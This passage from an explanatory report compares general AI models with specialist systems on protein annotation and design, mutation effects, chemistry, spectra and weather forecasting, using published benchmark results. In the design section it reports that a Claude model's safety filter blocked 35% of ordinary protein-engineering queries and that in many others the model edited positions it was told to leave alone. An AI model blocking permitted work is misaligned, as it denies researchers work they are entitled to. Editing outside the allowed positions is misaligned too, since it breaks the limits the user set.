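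This method fails when a model could not have read about the answer. On new proteins, GPT-5 usually recognised the reaction but did no better than guessing when it chose the enzyme's official code number. On proteins from 2020 it chose the right code 65.5% of the time, so it had probably memorised many of those codes. On the five tasks that models found hardest, GPT-5 averaged 66.8% for the 2020 proteins and 38.5% for the new ones. Scores on older protein tests may therefore considerably overstate how capable general models are.

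The specialised models also had trouble with the test's answer format. Rong and colleagues asked for some reasoning followed by a letter, in a fixed layout. GPT-5 complied almost every time, while BioMedGPT-R1 and Evolla never did. BioMedGPT-R1 still scored 31.8%, so the scoring evidently accepted some answers in other layouts. When given one worked example first, EvoLlama followed the layout almost perfectly and its accuracy rose from 24.3% to 30.0%, but Evolla's accuracy hardly changed. Poor instruction-following thus explains about six points of EvoLlama's 36-point deficit against GPT-5.

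All three specialists in *LiveProteinBench* are language models that can chat about proteins. Biologists more often annotate a new protein with software that searches for similar sequences or with a classifier trained for annotation, and the benchmark includes neither. GPT-5's lead therefore shows only that a strong general model is a better choice than these three science-tuned ones.

### Design from a written brief

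*VibeProteinBench* (Seo, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single model could carry out several stages of protein design from instructions in ordinary language.

- In recognition, the model answers questions about a protein's sequence, structure and function.
- In engineering, it receives a natural protein, a property to improve, such as solubility, and two lists of positions in the chain. It may change only the faulty positions on one list and must leave the important ones on the other alone. To pass, it must obey the lists, make the kinds of change that experts recommend, and produce a protein that prediction programs rate as sound.
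- In generation, it writes a new protein that should perform a described function or bind to a given molecule.

The table gives the percentage of queries that each model passed without tools.

| Model | Recognition | Engineering | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.6 | 56.7 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.8 | 40.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.0 | 38.3 | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
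| NatureLM-8×7B (science-tuned) | 26.5 | 3.3 | 15.7 |
| SciReasoner-8B (science-tuned) | 40.5 | 3.3 | 13.8 |
| TxGemma-27B (science-tuned) | 33.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In engineering, the science-tuned models could edit the permitted positions but seldom put a suitable amino acid there. SciReasoner obeyed the formal rules in 91.7% of queries but made the recommended kinds of change in only 5.0%. For NatureLM, the figures were 73.3% and 3.3%. GPT-5.4 obeyed the rules in 86.7% of queries and made the recommended kinds of change in 76.7%.

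NatureLM still scored highest on generation, and SciReasoner came third. Seo and colleagues conclude that training on protein data does help models generate new proteins. But NatureLM led Gemini by less than one percentage point, and TxGemma-27B came last despite its own scientific training. Every language model passed fewer than one in six generation queries.

Claude's low engineering score partly reflects Anthropic's restrictions on the model, because its safety filter blocked 35.0% of the queries. In another 36.7%, Claude made edits outside the permitted positions.

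Seo and colleagues also gave five of the general models a set of protein software tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's generation score doubled to 23.8%, and the largest Qwen3.5 model's engineering score rose from 45.0% to 65.0%. But some of the models relied heavily on the experts' lists. When they removed the lists and left the tools, Qwen3.5's score fell to 38.3%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 60.0% to 55.0%.

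The models had access to tools but often did not use them well. In 55.4% of attempts, the model submitted a sequence without checking its structure. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro predicted the shape of a new binding protein without its target and never tested whether the two would attach.

Two specialist design programs beat every language model on the binding queries. BoltzGen, which designs proteins to bind to a given target, passed 36.7% of them. BindCraft, which Seo and colleagues tried only on protein targets, passed 20.0%. Neither program took part in the engineering stage. Three other specialist models, which produce proteins from short descriptions, scored zero on that stage because they generated new proteins instead of editing the ones they were given.

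No one made any of these proteins in a laboratory. A design passes if other prediction programs rate it well, but those programs can assign high confidence to a protein that would not work. The models' scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how many designs would succeed.

### Predicting structure

AlphaFold learned the relation between a protein's sequence and its shape from examples, rather than working out the fold from the laws of physics. Its most useful clues come from evolution. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may keep working only if the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. The aligned sequences in AlphaFold's input contain these paired changes, which are evidence that two distant parts of the chain are close in space.

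Researchers test protein structure predictors every two years in a blind contest, using structures that scientists have solved but not yet released. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than earlier systems (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

Protein language models learn from the same evolutionary record by training on amino acid sequences, much as ordinary language models train on text. Developers train them to fill in hidden amino acids or to predict the next one. To do this well, a model has to learn which combinations of amino acids have survived evolution. ESMFold predicts structures from the internal representations of such a model, so it does not need an alignment of related sequences for each protein.

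Ordinary text contains little information about protein sequences and structures. A textbook may name an enzyme and describe its active site, but it does not print thousands of related sequences or the coordinates of every atom. General models have probably seen some sequence data during training, but much less than a model trained almost entirely on sequences.

General models can now predict some features of a protein's structure from its sequence. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports a test of Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon on 12 recently released proteins, without related sequences or built-in tools. All three did well above chance at predicting local structure, such as coils and strands, and at naming contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that touch. For one artificial protein, 11 of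 the 20 contacts that Fable 5.2 listed were correct. The models named the protein's function correctly in half of the cases or fewer, as judged by Claude models. Most of these correct answers were for proteins from large, well-known families, which the models may have recognised without using the structure.

This is the most direct test of 2026 general models on structure. It does not include AlphaFold, but the form of the answers still makes the difference fairly clear. AlphaFold outputs a position for every atom, while the general models gave a short list of contacts, many of them wrong, and an outline too rough for a chemist to design a drug to fit.

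*Calpha* (2026) describes an attempt to build structure prediction into a general model. Its developers gave Qwen3.5-9B sequence features from ESM2, a protein language model, and attached a part of SimpleFold, a structure predictor. When Qwen produces a special symbol, the SimpleFold part converts Qwen's internal state into coordinates. The combined system has a language interface and outputs whole structures, but on long chains it scored lower than a version that connected the two specialist parts without Qwen. The protein training also reduced Qwen's accuracy on a set of 350 general questions from 77.4% to 70.3%. The developers have not yet tested whether reasoning in words can improve a predicted shape.

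### Predicting the effects of mutations

A protein language model can estimate the effect of a mutation without any further training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives a standard formula for replacing amino acid a with b at position i:

s = log p(b at position i) − log p(a at position i)

The model computes both probabilities with position i hidden and the rest of the sequence visible. If it gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.20 and the replacement 0.02, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. A replacement with a probability of 0.10 would score about −0.7 and should do less harm. For several mutations, the scores are added together. The method works because natural selection has removed many harmful variants, so an amino acid that rarely occurs in a given setting often does not work there.

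The usual test is ProteinGym, which has 217 sets of laboratory measurements for amino acid substitutions. For each set, researchers made many variants of one protein and measured how well each worked. A model ranks the variants, and its score is the rank correlation between its order and the measured order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

Specialist systems are useful at this task but far from perfect. Teufel, Kollasch and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Protein Fitness Prediction via In-context Learning and Test-time Training*, tested several on a part of ProteinGym held back from training. ProGen, a protein language model, scored 0.41. Their own system, PRIMO, which had also learned from laboratory measurements of other proteins, scored 0.51. Training it briefly on only 128 measurements of the protein in question raised its score to 0.67, a larger gain than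 that from switching from ProGen to PRIMO.

Other specialist systems add different kinds of evidence. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) introduced PoET-2, which takes related sequences as input and can also use a structure. *MutAtlas* (2026) trained a protein language model on the combined outputs of sequence models, structure models and physics-based energy calculations.

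No general-purpose model from 2026 appears to have a published ProteinGym score, and *LiveProteinBench* does not cover mutations. The engineering stage of *VibeProteinBench* comes closest, but a model that can repair listed positions may still be bad at ranking thousands of similar variants. The specialists' lead in ranking variants therefore rests on their access to better data and on the apparent lack of any direct comparison with general models.

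In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics*, Karim, Alvi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies and concluded that adapted specialist models outperformed general-purpose ones, which they attributed to targeted pre-training. This agrees with the findings on structure and mutations. But the review is weak evidence about the newest models, because it covers only the general models that its studies tested. Its conclusion also covers genes and cells, so it is not specific to proteins.

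### General models that direct specialist tools

A general model can run a separate program to predict structures instead of predicting them itself. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) describes connecting general models to Rosetta, a long-established design program. Rosetta estimates a molecule's energy from largely physical rules and makes random changes to find a more stable arrangement. It can handle amino acids outside the usual 20, for which neural networks have few training examples, but it is hard to use.

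The general model reads a brief and a summary of the current designs, including their energy and any badly placed amino acids. It then chooses an action, such as redesigning the core with fewer water-loving amino acids or slightly bending the protein's backbone. Rosetta applies the action to many copies at once, a program keeps the best results, and the cycle repeats. Each run allowed 30 calls to the general model.

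In the main experiment, the agent had to find sequences that would fold into eight given shapes. Teneggi and colleagues compared it with ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen, two networks trained for this kind of work. They used ESMFold to predict each design's shape and measured its average distance from the target in ångströms (a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long). The agent came within 0.20 ångströms of the specialists on average and got closer to the target on four of the eight shapes. ESMFold usually gave the specialists' designs higher confidence scores. Teneggi and colleagues conclude that no single method dominates.

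The agent had an advantage in this comparison because the program that selected its best designs after each step used predictions from ESMFold, which also supplied the final score. ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen produced their designs without such feedback. Hiding ESMFold's results from the general model made little difference, but the selection program may still have used them. In predictions from AlphaFold 3, which played no part in the search, ProteinMPNN's designs had a slightly lower average error, at 0.5 ångströms against 0.8 for the agent with GPT-5. Simulations of how the molecules move showed no significant difference in stability. Both methods therefore seem to produce good designs, and ProteinMPNN may be slightly more accurate.

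ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen also take very little computing to run, while each step of the agent's work requires a call to a large language model and a long Rosetta calculation. A laboratory would have little reason to use the agent for an ordinary design problem of this type.

The agent is more useful for tasks that no specialist system has been trained to do. In a second experiment, it had to place a rare, chemically modified form of the amino acid tryptophan in the core of four proteins. ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen could not attempt this, so Teneggi and colleagues compared the agent with a fixed Rosetta procedure written by people. The agent with GPT-5 succeeded more often, and simulations suggested that its designs were more stable. On the hardest protein, it succeeded about 14.5% of the time, while the fixed procedure never succeeded. The fixed procedure was a reasonable first attempt rather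 than an expert's finished work, because a scientist would normally adjust it for each protein.

The general models also needed a lot of help with Rosetta. In one case, a model wrote settings that were meant to discourage designs with more than five prolines (a kind of amino acid) but encouraged them instead. GPT-5 wrote settings of this type correctly only about 70% of the time. Teneggi and colleagues then created a simpler notation and a small program to translate it. With these, every model they tested was right at least 98.8% of the time. None of the models could reliably write a complete Rosetta script from scratch.

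For a laboratory choosing a system, Agent Rosetta is a general-purpose way to get specialist results, and it can do jobs that the trained networks cannot. The result is much weaker evidence of what the general model knows about proteins, because Rosetta supplied the physics, ESMFold predicted the shapes, and people wrote the interface, while the general model decided what to try next.

General models depend on specialist systems for knowledge about proteins that they don't have. Without its tools, a general model passes few design queries and gives only a rough outline of a structure. In machine-checked proof, by contrast, developers could often remove the specialised prover and lose little, because the general model could find the proofs itself with Lean's feedback.

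The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of broad training. To run Rosetta, a model must follow a brief, interpret error messages and plan several steps ahead. A model trained only on science and programming might learn to do all of that, but nobody has tested one in this role.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent found short repeated stretches of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human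 scientists did the laboratory experiments. The system's function is still unknown, and the results came out as a preprint, without peer review.

Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He said the team had studied the system for four years without publishing (the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*). He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with partial help from his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that Claude had not trained on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to that input.

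Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of the training data, so the question of credit remains open. The answer would help show how much Claude can discover unaided, but it matters less for the comparison with specialist systems, because none of them searched the same database for the same kind of pattern.

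## How do they compare in chemistry, materials and weather forecasting?

Ordinary text contains much more information about chemistry than about protein structure. Chemists publish their reactions and measurements in words, and they can write a molecule as a short string of characters called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. General-purpose models answer written chemistry questions very well and rival standard software at predicting one common kind of spectrum. Specialist systems are better at predicting whether a reaction will work and at identifying molecules that few people have written about. Text-trained models have no practical way to replace specialist systems for predicting the forces between atoms or the weather.

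### Written questions

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza et al., 2025) compares language models with chemists on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions with known answers. The best models scored higher on average than the best chemists in the study, but the models still failed some basic tasks and were overconfident. According to *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, the team invited colleagues to take part, so the leading experts on each topic might have scored higher than the chemists in the study.

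Reasoning models do much better than other models on chemistry questions that require a short answer instead of a multiple-choice selection. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) presents 816 such questions. Three reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 50–57% right without tools, while models that answered without reasoning first got 3–7%.

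By August 2026, general-purpose AI could answer nearly all basic questions about molecules. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 800 such questions, including how many rings a molecule has and how much it weighs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 95.9%, at about nine cents per question. But most of the correct answers came from RDKit, a free chemistry program that calculates them directly. A chemist who needs these numbers is still better off using RDKit, or having the general model run it.

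### ether0 and molecular design

Designing a molecule is harder than describing one. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the categories that Narayanan and colleagues used. They took the first training examples for their chemistry model, ether0, from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. To train ether0 by reinforcement learning, they also needed programs that could score each proposed molecule.

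In one type of problem, ether0 had to make a molecule more soluble without changing its central framework. A separate model estimated the new molecule's solubility, and a program checked that the framework was unchanged. In another, ether0 had to propose a reaction that would make a given molecule. The starting materials had to be for sale, and the Molecular Transformer, a specialist system, had to predict that they would react to produce the target. ether0 therefore learned partly from specialist systems and may have learned some of their mistakes. It also proposed molecules with undesirable chemical groups, so its developers removed such answers from the fine-tuning data and later added a reward for better ones.

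The finished model beat every general model in the comparison on all the tasks whose answer was a molecule or a reaction, and also beat four people working with drawing software. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% scored by OpenAI's o1.

ether0 also beat the Molecular Transformer at predicting the product of a reaction. After 46,000 training examples it was right 70% of the time, while the Molecular Transformer, with nearly 480,000 examples from another collection, was right 64.1% of the time. The test reactions came from the same collection as ether0's training data, which probably helped it. But when Narayanan and colleagues retrained the Molecular Transformer from scratch on ether0's roughly 60,000 reactions, it never exceeded 30%. ether0's general pre-training may explain much of that gap, although ether0 is also a far larger network.

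This training caused ether0 to lose its base model's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions. Its developers did not train it to use tools and did not expect it to do well in inorganic chemistry.

No published test appears to compare the leading general models of 2026 with ether0 on all of its tasks. Open general models from 2025 had not mastered those tasks. GPT-oss-120b, the top model on ml-jku's *ChemSets Leaderboard*, scored 18.9% on the ether0 part of that benchmark. *Chem-R* (2025) describes another specialist chemistry model, with 8 billion parameters, that beat both ether0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overall.

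Chemistry training does not guarantee such results. On ml-jku's *MolecularIQ Leaderboard*, the chemistry-tuned models ChemLLM and ChemDFM-13B scored 1.4% and 2.4%, hardly better than the 1.2% of Mistral-7B, an old general model. Some low scores may come from trouble with the test format, since *CHEMSETS* warns that chemistry models' results depend heavily on prompt wording and answer layout.

### Will a reaction work?

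Wang and colleagues also tested general models on 640 reactions from the laboratory of their company, Onepot AI. The results were private, so no model could have had access to them. Each model was given the ingredients, intended product and conditions, and had to predict whether the reaction had succeeded. Half of the reactions had succeeded, so guessing would score 50%.

The specialist in this test was a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models. It multiplies each feature of a reaction by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Trained on the company's data, it averaged 76%. The best general model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 65%, and most of the others scored between 50% and 60%. Opus 5 beat the regression on only one of the eight reaction types, by two points. On Suzuki couplings, a standard way of joining two carbon atoms, the regression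 scored 73% and the best general model scored 56%.

More reasoning did not help. Opus 5's average fell from 65% at low effort to 62% at high effort. Wang and colleagues argue that the result of a reaction generally cannot be worked out from first principles, so a model without the relevant experience has little to reason from. In a further test on 95 pairs of Suzuki reactions that differed only in their catalyst, no general model chose the successful reaction significantly more often than chance.

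The regression had a considerable advantage because it had seen results from the same laboratory, while the general models had seen none. The test shows that a small amount of relevant data can help more than a great deal of general knowledge, but it does not show how well a general model would do with the same data in its prompt.

### Planning a synthesis

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2026) did give general models relevant data for retrosynthesis, the task of working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients that could make it. For *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage*, they built a database of 2.71 million reactions. For each target molecule, a search program found five recorded reactions with similar products and put them in the model's prompt. All 14 general models did better with these examples.

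The table gives the percentage of targets for which each system's first answer exactly matched the recorded ingredients. The team trained RetroStepLM-RAG, its own 4-billion-parameter specialist, on the database, and the model also received five precedents for each target.

| System | USPTO-50K, older patents | Reactions from 2001–2024 | Reactions from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 42.9 | 27.5 | 22.9 |
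| Gemini 3.8 Flash with precedents | 70.8 | 69.3 | 35.7 |
| RetroStepLM-RAG | 72.8 | 72.4 | 39.4 |

When given precedents from a large new database, Gemini beat all eight of the published specialist models that Sun and colleagues tested. Those models had to rely on their original training, so Gemini's win reflects the data as much as the model. RetroStepLM-RAG, which had the same database, beat Gemini by only two to four points. It too was developed from a general language model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

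Sun and colleagues also tested whether looking up a reaction could replace training on it. They removed about half of the reaction types in their test sets from both the training data and the database, then trained versions of RetroStepLM-RAG on what remained. On reactions of the missing types from 2001–2024, these versions averaged 13.0% accuracy. Restoring the reactions to the database, without further training, raised this to 58.0%. For 2025 reactions, accuracy rose from 4.9% to 23.1%. A model can therefore get much of its specialist knowledge from a database when it needs it.

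These scores understate how often the answers would be useful, because a different but workable set of ingredients counts as wrong. They also vary widely between general models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 1.1% on USPTO-50K without precedents and 36.9% with them. *RxnNano* (2026) reports 8.6–12.2% for the older DeepSeek-V3 and concludes that general ability does not transfer directly to chemistry. Gemini's results without precedents suggest that this conclusion is too strong for newer models.

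Complete multi-step plans were much harder. In *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* (2026), general models such as GLM-5 and chemistry-tuned models such as ChemDFM-R all scored 1.9% or less without training for the task. Part of the problem was that they lacked information about which starting materials the test allowed. The chemistry-tuned models' low scores suggest that general chemistry training did not replace training in this kind of planning.

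### Identifying molecules from spectra

Chemists identify a molecule by working out which structure fits their measurements of it. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives a list of peaks, one for each distinct type of hydrogen or carbon atom. A peak's position, or shift, measured in parts per million (ppm), depends mostly on the atom's immediate surroundings.

Anthropic tested its own model against two standard programs, ChemDraw and MestReNova, at predicting NMR shifts for 20 compounds from recent preprints. Kamber (2026), in *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 predicted carbon shifts with an average error of 1.37 ppm, against 1.48 ppm for MestReNova. Its average error for hydrogen shifts was 0.079 ppm, the lowest of any tool tested. Claude also worked out structures from spectra, and identified eight simpler molecules on all three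 attempts. For seven molecules that were more complex, it was also given the starting material of the reaction, and it found the right structure in at least two of three attempts.

These are impressive results for a model without tools, but the compounds came from only four chemical families. The test also left out dedicated programs for finding structures, which usually need more elaborate NMR measurements. The test therefore shows that a general model can compete with everyday software, but not that it can beat the best specialist system.

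Tandem mass spectrometry is more sensitive than NMR but harder to interpret. The instrument breaks a molecule into charged fragments and records their masses, but the fragments can rearrange as they form, so the peaks do not correspond neatly to parts of the molecule. *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in MS/MS Structural Elucidation* (Asher, Stienstra and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 100 spectra. Half came from molecules with at least 100 linked records in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and half from molecules with none. Every system also received the molecule's chemical formula.

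The specialist systems were generators, networks that propose structures directly from a spectrum. When Claude worked with a generator, it also had two smaller tools for testing candidate structures. The middle columns show the percentage of molecules that each system identified with its first answer.

| System | Well documented | Undocumented | Cost per spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 52 | 2 | $1.27 |
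| MS-GPT alone | 48 | 18 | $0.04 |
| LSM-GEN alone | 60 | 32 | $0.05 |
| Claude with MS-GPT | 86 | 26 | $1.15 |
| Claude with LSM-GEN | 80 | 38 | $1.26 |

Claude alone identified only one of the 50 undocumented molecules, so it was probably recognising the famous ones from its training data. The generators' accuracy was also lower on undocumented molecules, which had fewer close relatives in the generators' training data, but it fell much less than Claude's. Giving Claude the smaller tools without a generator left its accuracy at 2%. When LSM-GEN's list of candidates included the right structure for an undocumented molecule, Claude nearly always ranked it first.

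Asher and colleagues work for Matterworks, which makes LSM-GEN, so they have an interest in showing that general models need specialist tools. But MS-GPT, which comes from another group, showed the same pattern.

On 1,000 spectra like these, LSM-GEN alone would identify about 460 molecules for about $46, while Claude alone would identify 270 for $1,270. Adding Claude to LSM-GEN would raise the total to about 590 but cost $1,260, or more than $9 for each of the 130 extra identifications. A single sample can contain thousands of spectra, so Asher and colleagues suggest using cheaper methods for most of them and saving the general model for the few that matter most.

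### Properties of molecules and materials

Chemists also want to predict properties such as toxicity or solubility from a molecule's structure. Specialist systems often represent the molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. *MolE-RAG* (2026) compared such systems with language models that could retrieve information relevant to each molecule. The language models closed most of the gap with the graph models on numerical properties and on three of six yes-or-no tasks, but the graph models still predicted toxicity better.

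The tests came from MoleculeNet, an old public collection, so some of the language models' success may come from memorization. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models retrieving molecular properties down to individual digits. A model that remembers a published value will look accurate on a public test but may do badly on a molecule nobody has measured.

In materials science, a small specialist has matched the strongest general model on difficult written problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% on *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research and development problems. Extra training on materials science raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open general model, from 36.7% to 55.4%, which is within the margin of error of Astra's score. Although the benchmark's developers also made the adapted model and knew what kinds of problem it would face, a gain of almost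 19 points is large.

### Forces between atoms

A machine-learned interatomic model takes the element and position of every atom in a molecule or material and outputs their total energy, E, and the force on each atom. The force on atom i is

F_i = −∂E/∂r_i

where r_i is the atom's position. The atom is pushed in whichever direction lowers the energy fastest. These models learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow. Developers often build physical rules into the network, so that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. Meta's UMA, released in 2025, is a model of this type that covers molecules, catalysts and crystals.

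Chemists simulate how atoms move with a program that repeatedly calculates the forces and moves every atom a tiny distance. Each step usually covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, so simulating one nanosecond takes about a million force calculations. The cheapest general model in *onepot-Bench 0* cost 0.35 cents for a simple question about one molecule. At that price, a million answers would cost $3,500, and at one second each they would take more than 11 days.

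Accuracy is also a problem. Textbooks explain why atoms attract and repel each other, but contain very few of the numerical examples a network would need to learn the exact forces in a new arrangement. Small errors also build up over a million simulation steps. A general model is more useful for writing and running the simulation program, much as it can direct protein design software.

### Weather forecasting

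Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) predicts the weather from two descriptions of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. Each description covers a grid of 1,038,240 points on the Earth's surface, spaced a quarter of a degree apart. Each point has five surface measurements, such as temperature and rainfall, and six more, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 heights. That makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million in all. GraphCast outputs the same set of numbers for six hours later, then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, taking 40 steps to produce a ten-day forecast.

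GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records and contains no language model. Its developers reported that it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. A very good forecast therefore doesn't require broad training. GraphCast still depends on conventional physics, because weather agencies use physical models to turn scattered observations into the complete grids it requires as input.

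A text-trained model could not realistically produce this output. In August 2026, according to Asher and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 cost $25 per million output tokens. Even if each number took only one token, writing one six-hour step would cost about $5,900, and a ten-day forecast about $236,000. GraphCast produces the whole forecast in less than a minute on a single specialised chip. The language model's training also gives no reason to think it could get the numbers right.

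GraphCast gives a single forecast, which doesn't show how uncertain the weather is. Its successor GenCast (2024) starts each prediction from random noise and refines it into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. Repeating this with different noise gives a range of possible forecasts, from which meteorologists can estimate the chance of a storm. One 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on one chip. Google's WeatherNext 2 (2025) is faster. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own machine-learned model alongside its physics-based model since 2025.

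### Which tasks favour which system?

A general model can fail even when the question fits in a prompt. Claude did well with NMR spectra but badly with mass spectra, though both are short lists of numbers. Textbooks explain how an atom's surroundings affect its NMR peak, and those rules carry over to new molecules. The link between a molecule and the fragments in its mass spectrum is harder to state as rules, so a system needs a very large number of examples. The generators' training included simulated spectra for more than 450,000 molecules.

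Automatic checking helps any system trained with it. Narayanan and colleagues used it to turn a general model into ether0, and the makers of general models could add the same problems to their own training. But each answer about a reaction's outcome requires an experiment, so whoever owns the laboratory results has an advantage. Weather forecasts are easy to check against decades of records, but a language model gains little from this because the data are so large and so purely numerical.

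Even when a general model is accurate, the choice between it and a specialist system often depends on how many predictions are needed. A chemist with one important unknown molecule can easily afford $1.26 for the best available answer, but that price is hard to justify for every spectrum in a large sample. A general model can set up a simulation with a million steps, but it can't feasibly compute each step.

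## Is the advantage due to broad training or to scale?

General-purpose models are usually larger, newer and better funded than the specialist systems they beat, so their advantage may have little to do with broad training. The closest comparisons suggest that size, computing power and training on the task itself account for much of it. These comparisons do not show how much breadth adds, because most of the specialist language models tested also had broad pre-training.

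### What would a fair test hold fixed?

Several differences besides breadth could explain a general model's win:

- General models tend to have more parameters. Google has not disclosed the size of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is probably much larger than Goedel-Prover-V2, which it beat in Lean.
- They are often newer, by a year in the case of the Mathematical Olympiad medals.
- Their developers can usually afford more computing power for training.
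- They may have practised the task, as Google's 2025 Olympiad entry had.
- They may have a larger budget or a better scaffold, which alone doubled Gemini's score in Lean.

Unequal conditions can also favour the specialist, as they did when only the simple regression had seen a laboratory's earlier reactions.

A fair test would compare a broad model with a narrow one that differed only in being trained without text from outside the field. The two models would have the same architecture, size, data from the field, later training, tools and budget for each problem.

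Even then, the experimenters would have to decide what to do with the computing power that the narrow model saves. Suppose the broad model trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which 1 trillion are scientific. If the narrow model trains only on the scientific trillion, it gets the same science but a tenth of the training, and it might do worse simply because it trained for less time. If the experimenters instead use the saved computing power to train it on more science, the two models get the same amount of training, but there may not be another 9 trillion tokens of good scientific text, and repeating the same text brings smaller and smaller gains. A developer choosing between a science-only AI and a general one would care most about the comparison with equal computing power, because the developer could use the saved computing power to train the science-only AI for longer.

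### Science-tuned models against general ones

General models clearly outperform specialist ones in comparisons that don't control for factors such as scale. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra, microscope images and gels. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science-tuned models 25.0%. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 54.9%. The best science-tuned model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%, ahead of several mid-range general models.

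All four science-tuned models belong to Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern series. The result is therefore better evidence about one developer's models than about scientific training in general. One of them, Intern-S1-Pro, has a trillion parameters, so its low score is unlikely to be due to small size.

The errors suggest another explanation, which is that the general models may be better at reading images. For a typical model, about a third of the mistakes came from misreading details in an image, such as the exact value of a point on a curve. A model that reads images badly will do badly on this test even if it knows a lot of chemistry. Broad training might help, since a model can practise reading graphs from any field, but the general models may also have better image-processing components. Han and colleagues, who work at Alibaba and included its general Qwen models in the test, acknowledge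 that the comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of scale and training.

*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) shows the mismatch in resources more clearly. It compares four science-tuned models with three general ones, and the general models did better overall on truthfulness, resistance to altered questions, safety and research ethics. But two of the science-tuned models, SciGLM and Darwin1.5, have only 6 and 7 billion parameters. A third, FORGE-L, has 25.6 billion and trained on 257 billion tokens. Llama 4 Scout, one of the general models, has 109 billion parameters and trained on roughly 40 trillion tokens, more than 150 times as many as FORGE-L. Safety and ethics are also poor measures of scientific ability, because they depend a good deal on how developers train a model to behave.

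The fourth science-tuned model was Galactica, which Meta released in 2022. It has 120 billion parameters, slightly more than Llama 4 Scout, and Meta trained it on papers, textbooks and other scientific material instead of general web text. Meta reported at its release that it recalled scientific equations correctly 68.2% of the time, against 49.0% for GPT-3, a larger general model. Recalling equations mostly tests memory, which favours a model trained mainly on scientific text. Still, Galactica is one of the few large models with almost entirely scientific training, and it initially outperformed a leading general model on a scientific task. The models it was compared with in 2025 had far more training and used newer methods, so its weaker results then are weak evidence that its narrow training was a mistake.

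*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares models of the same size on problems from the American astronomy olympiad. GPT-5 graded each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The table gives the percentage of available points earned on the 204 problems without images.

| Model | Type | Score |
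|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | general | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | general | 65.4 |
| AstroSage 70B | astronomy-tuned | 33.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | general | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | general | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | general | 12.0 |
| AstroSage 8B | astronomy-tuned | 10.0 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | astronomy-tuned | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general | 1.7 |

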